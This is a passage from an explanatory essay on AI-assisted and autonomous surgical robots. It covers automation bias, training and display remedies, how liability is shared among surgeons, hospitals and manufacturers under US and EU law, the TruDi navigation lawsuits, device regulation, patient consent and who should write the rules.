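Future surgeons might not acquire the skill at all. A researcher who observed hundreds of robotic operations at five hospitals and interviewed staff at 13 more over two years wrote on KevinMD (2018) that robotic surgery had disrupted the usual ways of training surgeons. Only a minority of trainees found an effective alternative. This happened even though the robots were teleoperated, with a surgeon controlling every movement.

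### Training, displays and pauses

Supporters of supervised autonomy can answer that people can learn to use these systems properly. One trial gave 44 physicians 20 hours of training in AI, including how to find its errors. They then worked on six diagnostic cases, and half of the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the wrong advice still influenced physicians despite their training. So the training was not enough, but because all 44 physicians received it, the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

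Practising the operation itself may be more useful than lessons about bias. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* argues that the real test of training is whether a surgeon still performs well once the guidance is gone. A hospital could have each surgeon complete some operations without the robot's help and take over in simulated failures. This would take up operating time, and hospitals would have to do it while the robot was working well and the practice seemed least necessary.

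Better displays are another remedy. The hepatocystic review recommends prompts when a surgeon has to decide, instead of colouring the picture continuously. It also recommends that displays distinguish structures the camera can see from those the software has inferred, and avoid any wording or signal that seems to authorise a cut. GoNoGoNet's green zones come close to such a signal. The randomised trial that includes GoNoGoNet could show how surgeons respond to advice when they can also move the tissue and the camera. BiotechHunter lists the trial as having 70 participants and being due to finish in July 2026.

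Showing why the software reached its conclusion can help someone notice a bad reason, but it can also make a wrong answer look well supported. Studies have had mixed results. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which explanations reduced automation bias among the least experienced radiologists from 41.7% to 20%. Even the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six cases with manipulated advice. In an earlier study, reported in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, clinicians who received biased predictions were right 61.7% of the time without explanations and 63.9% with them, not a significant improvement.

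The thyroid review recommends recording the clinician's own decision, then the software's result, then the final decision. It also recommends that the software decline to answer when the input is unsuitable. A surgical robot could, for example, pause before cutting a duct, prompt the surgeon to identify both structures, and only then display its own assessment. If the surgeon's identification and the robot's assessment differed, the surgeon would have to take an X-ray or call a colleague before continuing.

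For cuts that nobody can undo, the most promising remedy seems to be a pause in which the surgeon forms a judgement before seeing the robot's. A 30-second pause before each of the two cuts in a gallbladder removal would add only one minute. If the robot paused before every small movement, however, surgeons would probably start to confirm each one without looking.

A pause also has to make the surgeon suspicious enough to look properly. The surgeons in Way and colleagues' series misread most of the routine X-rays that showed an injury, but nearly always found the injury when they already suspected one. An alarm that signalled only that something was unusual might therefore help a surgeon find an error that the software couldn't identify, provided it hadn't sounded too often for no reason.

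## Who answers for a decision a robot makes

Suppose the surgeon pauses, checks the anatomy and agrees with the robot, but the common bile duct is still cut. The patient will need more surgery, an explanation and probably compensation. A robot can't explain the injury, pay damages or lose a licence, so a person or organisation has to answer for it.

Better performance would make such injuries rarer without settling who answers for them. If robots injured the duct in 1 of every 1,000 operations and surgeons in 3 of every 1,000, a hospital would have a good reason to use the robot, but the one injured patient would still need someone to take responsibility. Responsibility is therefore a separate reason to leave decisions with surgeons, who are identifiable, licensed and insured, and can tell a patient what they did and why.

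A company can also be identifiable and insured, so this reason is strongest while the law is clear only about the surgeon's liability. Granados and colleagues argue that liability becomes clearer if software offers options and the surgeon selects one. That is probably true, but mainly because the surgeon would then carry most of the liability.

### The same injury with two robots

If a surgeon controlling a da Vinci cuts the bile duct, the patient's lawyer would start with the surgeon's decisions. An injury alone doesn't prove negligence, which is care below the standard of a reasonably competent surgeon. A video showing that the surgeon had achieved the critical view of safety would help the defence. A surgeon who cut through unclear anatomy without imaging the ducts or considering a bail-out procedure would be much harder to defend.

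The hospital may have to pay for the negligence of a surgeon it employs. It could also be at fault if it neglected the robot's maintenance or let an undertrained surgeon use it. The manufacturer would be liable if it had failed to warn of a known danger or if a defect caused the cut, for example because the scissors kept moving after the surgeon's hand had stopped. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical* (2017), the Washington State Supreme Court held that the da Vinci's maker had a duty to warn the hospital that bought the robot, as well as the surgeon. The developer of the control software could be responsible only if the software had failed. Engineers could check for such a failure by comparing the recorded movements of the handles with those of the instruments.

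A future product that works like SRT-H might make the same cut after a surgeon has prepared the anatomy. The software would choose each step and the path of the scissors while the surgeon watched.

If the surgeon mistook the common duct for the cystic duct and the robot cut the tube the surgeon had prepared, the decisive error would still be the surgeon's. If the robot cut a different tube, the surgeon could be at fault only for poor supervision. A court would then have to decide whether a competent supervisor would have stopped the scissors in time, and there is no standard for that yet because hardly anyone has supervised a robot in this way.

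The hospital would be responsible for more than before, since it chose the robot, trained the supervisors and perhaps installed a camera unlike those in the training data. But the manufacturer's responsibility would change most. The patient would have to show that the robot's policy was defective, which is difficult if it worked as designed, does better than surgeons on average and was wrong about this one patient. Many American states require evidence of a safer alternative design. For a learned policy, that might be a version trained on more inflamed gallbladders, but retraining can improve results in one kind of case and worsen them in another, so an expert would have to test the alternative on both kinds.

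The developer might be a separate company that trained the policy and sold it to the manufacturer. If the hospital then trained it further on its own recordings, three organisations would have influenced the robot's movement, and each could blame the others' data.

### What the law has settled

| Question | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Does a surgeon answer for their own negligence? | Yes, under state law | Yes, under national law |
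| Is software a product, so that its maker can be liable without proof of negligence? | Courts differ | Yes, for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 |
| Can a regulator's approval block a patient's claim against the manufacturer? | Often, for the highest-risk devices; usually not for the rest | Not by itself |
| How closely must a surgeon watch a robot that chooses its own steps? | Unsettled | Unsettled |
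| Is a policy defective if it beats surgeons on average but fails one patient? | Unsettled | Unsettled |

In the United States, Congress barred states from adding to the federal requirements for medical devices, and the Supreme Court has held that this blocks many injury claims once a device has passed premarket approval, the FDA's strictest review. Judge Costa (2014) wrote in *Schouest v. Medtronic, Inc* that patients suing the makers of such devices must follow "a narrow path" between two federal doctrines. Roughly, they must show that the company broke a federal rule and that the same conduct was also wrong under state law. Winston & Strawn's *District Court Recognizes Loper Bright Does Not Undermine Basis for Express Preemption* describes a July 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Missouri rejected a new attempt to get round the federal bar on such claims.

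Most surgical robots have reached the American market through a lighter review, so their makers usually can't rely on this defence. Granados and colleagues think more autonomous robots may need to move to the highest risk class. Patients would then get a more thoroughly tested robot but could find it harder to sue the maker if the robot injured them.

The European Union has dealt with some of the problems of proof. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including updates within the manufacturer's control. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. It can also presume that a product was defective or that the defect caused the injury, if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be right. In 2025, the Commission withdrew a companion proposal on negligence involving AI, so national law still governs claims against surgeons and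 hospitals.

### The TruDi lawsuits

No patient seems to have sued over a robot that chose its own surgical step, since such robots have not reached ordinary practice. The closest lawsuits involve TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. The surgeon makes every movement. In 2021, Acclarent announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi to identify parts of the anatomy and calculate a path between two points the surgeon picks.

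*As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation republished by Tuoi Tre News, compares reports to the FDA before and after the change. In about three years before it, the FDA received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. According to those reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the injuries allegedly involved wrong information about an instrument's location. The increase is worrying, but the reports can be incomplete or duplicated, and they don't establish causes. A proper comparison would also require the number of operations in each period.

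Two patients who had strokes after sinus operations in 2022 and 2023 are suing in Texas. They allege that the AI contributed to damage to a carotid artery, which supplies the brain. One suit also alleges that Acclarent set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations, and its current owner, Integra LifeSciences, says no credible evidence links the AI to any injury. Reuters could not verify the patients' claims, and no court seems to have ruled on whether the AI was at fault.

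The first patient's attempt to find out whom to sue shows how hard it can be to tell who is responsible. According to *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas* (Walker, 2024), she wanted to know whether to blame the surgeon, the doctor monitoring her nerves or the navigation system. Her lawyer said that the surgeon's records showed he had no idea he was near the artery, and that the monitoring company's representative had indicated that everything seemed to be working. She asked to question Acclarent before filing suit, partly to learn who had supplied the AI. The appeals court refused because she had not shown why she needed to do so before suing. It did not decide whether the device was defective.

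Even the identity of the manufacturer is in dispute. Acclarent says it only distributed TruDi. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall TruDi Navigation System* (2023) lists Acclarent under "Recalling Firm/Manufacturer" but names Biosense Webster as the original applicant for clearance.

That recall was for a confirmed fault in which the software showed the tip of certain curettes (scraping instruments) in the wrong place. The FDA attributed the fault to a software design change. The two lawsuits concern operations with balloons, so the recall doesn't show what happened to those patients. RegDataLab's *Z-0420-2026 Class II Ongoing* (2025) records a second recall, over combinations of an adapter and a tracker that could make the system inaccurate. Neither recall record mentions AI.

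On 21 September 2026, another Texas appeals court rejected a petition from Acclarent over the disclosure of redacted parts of documents in a lawsuit, according to the Arabic-language newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat. The ruling concerned access to evidence, but documents showing how a company tested its software may eventually determine the outcome of a case like this.

### What regulators allow a robot to do

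Regulators influence who decides by clearing a device for a stated use. The Dexter robot, for example, needed separate FDA clearances for hernia repair and gallbladder removal.

The FDA has three main routes to market. Under the 510(k) route, a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. The De Novo route is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and premarket approval is for the highest-risk devices. Granados and colleagues warn of "predicate creep" under 510(k), in which each new model adds a feature and claims equivalence to the last. A robot could progress from holding a camera to choosing where to cut through a series of changes that each seemed small.

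Most AI devices don't need testing on patients before they reach the American market. Tuoi Tre News cites a study that linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came within a year of authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

A stated use may also be too broad to protect a patient with unusual anatomy. "Gallbladder removal" covers both a healthy organ and one stuck to the bowel, even if the robot's policy was trained only on healthy ones. American doctors can legally use a device outside its stated use, although the manufacturer can't promote this. The FDA could limit a robot that chose its own steps to a narrower use, such as clipping and cutting after a surgeon has confirmed the critical view in an uninflamed gallbladder. A surgeon who found severe inflammation would then have to take over, and would find it hard to defend letting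 the robot continue.

Learning systems add another difficulty, because the FDA traditionally authorises a device in the form the company submitted. A company can now include a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes it intends to make, how it will test them and their risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Retraining a policy for a new endoscope might fit such a plan, but extending it from clipping ducts to choosing a bail-out procedure almost certainly would not, because the intended use would change.

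The European Union's Medical Device Regulation relies on the manufacturer's stated purpose for a device. Independent organisations called notified bodies assess all but the lowest-risk devices. One rule in the regulation puts a treatment device in the highest risk class if its built-in diagnostic function largely determines how it treats the patient. A robot that identified the cystic duct and then decided to cut it could well fall under that rule.

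Article 14 of the AI Act also requires human oversight. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The design must also let supervisors stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not help much, since wrong advice still influenced physicians who had trained to spot it.

The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that already need outside certification, including surgical robots. The Commission has also proposed revising the device rules so that most of these duties would no longer apply directly to medical devices. Article 14 could therefore change before any surgical robot has to comply with it.

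### What patients agree to

A patient who consents to a robotic operation may not know whether the surgeon or the software will choose where to cut. Jacobs (2026), in *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, argues that patients must understand who or what is operating and who is accountable if something goes wrong. At present, an honest surgeon would have to tell the patient that nobody is sure who is accountable.

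Granados and colleagues would separate consent to AI in the operation from consent to reuse of the patient's data, so a patient could accept the robot's help but refuse to let a company train software on video of the surgery. They also want patients to be able to change their minds later without reading pages of technical detail.

For a gallbladder removal, a short explanation would cover most of what the patient needs to know: which steps the robot performs, who identifies the duct, whether the surgeon can stop a cut in time, and what happens if the tissue is badly inflamed. Signing the consent form wouldn't excuse negligence, because the patient accepts known risks, not careless treatment.

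The Pew Research Center asked about 11,000 American adults in December 2022 whether they would want an AI-driven robot used in their own surgery. Forty percent said yes and 59% said no. The survey is old for such a fast-moving subject, and people may answer differently when their own surgeon recommends the robot or the alternative is a long wait. The survey's result is consistent with the interview study in which every participant expected the surgeon to be in the room.

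### Blaming the person who was watching

A surgeon may be held responsible for a robot's movement they could not have stopped. For example, they may have the formal power to intervene, but the alarm sounds only after the scissors have closed. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for the failure of a system they had little control over.

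Singer (2026), in *Who Should Govern Surgical AI?*, proposes basing liability on control. Manufacturers would answer for defects in how they design, train and update a system, and clinicians for decisions they actually control. He expects courts to blame surgeons by default if there are no clear rules. Singer writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, and prefers clear liability rules to more regulation in advance.

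His principle is sensible, but supervised autonomy divides control of a single movement between the robot and the surgeon. One way to apply the principle is to measure how long a trained surgeon takes to recognise a wrong movement and stop it. If the robot can do irreversible damage in less time than that, the manufacturer should answer for the damage unless the surgeon made an earlier mistake, such as starting the robot on unsuitable anatomy. A court could also divide the damages between the manufacturer and the surgeon, for example if the robot moved to the wrong duct and the surgeon ignored a clear warning for ten seconds.

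Any such division needs a record of what the robot saw, which instruction the software chose, which version was running and what the surgeon did. SRT-H's plain-English instructions would make part of this record easy to read but wouldn't show why the planner chose them. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs, and the organisations using them must retain those logs for at least six months. Six months looks too short for surgery. The first TruDi patient had two years to sue and was still trying to identify the right defendant two weeks before her deadline.

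The remaining remedy is to limit what the robot may do. If it can't cut until the surgeon has identified the duct without seeing the software's choice, the surgeon has real control over that decision and can fairly answer for it. The manufacturer would still answer for the error if the robot then cut something else.

### Surgeons' part in writing the rules

Singer was responding to a 2026 commentary in *JAMA Surgery* that calls for surgeons to lead the governance of AI in the operating room. The commentary objects that the FDA's guidance and the AI Act don't define human oversight for decisions that take seconds. It warns that engineers, administrators and regulators will otherwise write rules that misplace liability and erode surgeons' skills. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026), a news article in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, quotes what appears to be the same commentary as saying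 that many surgical societies lack permanent liaisons with regulators, while technology developers are constantly present. Congdon concludes that the surgeon should probably be the final decision-maker, but that liability remains unresolved.

Surgical organisations have mostly called for standards and have not yet settled who pays for an injury. A January 2026 article in the American College of Surgeons' *Bulletin* says no established guidelines govern the use of AI. Jacobs, writing in a personal capacity, wants an effort comparable to the hospital standards that the College helped to create in the twentieth century. In *Governance Framework for Safe and Ethical Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Surgery*, Hassan, Coert and colleagues (2026) used repeated rounds of expert voting to agree on a framework. It covers software that supports decisions, not robots that carry them out.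 OR Manager (2025) reports that another group wants surgeons to have the final say over AI-assisted technology.

Singer objects that surgeons could use this authority to protect their own position, as he thinks doctors have done by restricting what nurse practitioners may do. Surgeons can also have financial ties to the companies they would help regulate. The surgeon in both TruDi cases received more than $550,000 in consulting fees from Acclarent through 2024, according to a federal database cited by Tuoi Tre News. Jacobs cites a study that found surgeons who received more money from industry used robots more, although the study doesn't show that the payments caused this.

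The committees still need surgeons' advice despite these conflicts, because few other people know how long it takes to recognise the wrong duct or what a safe hand-over requires. But the conflicts are a reason to disclose payments and to give patients, nurses and independent engineers a vote on the same committees.
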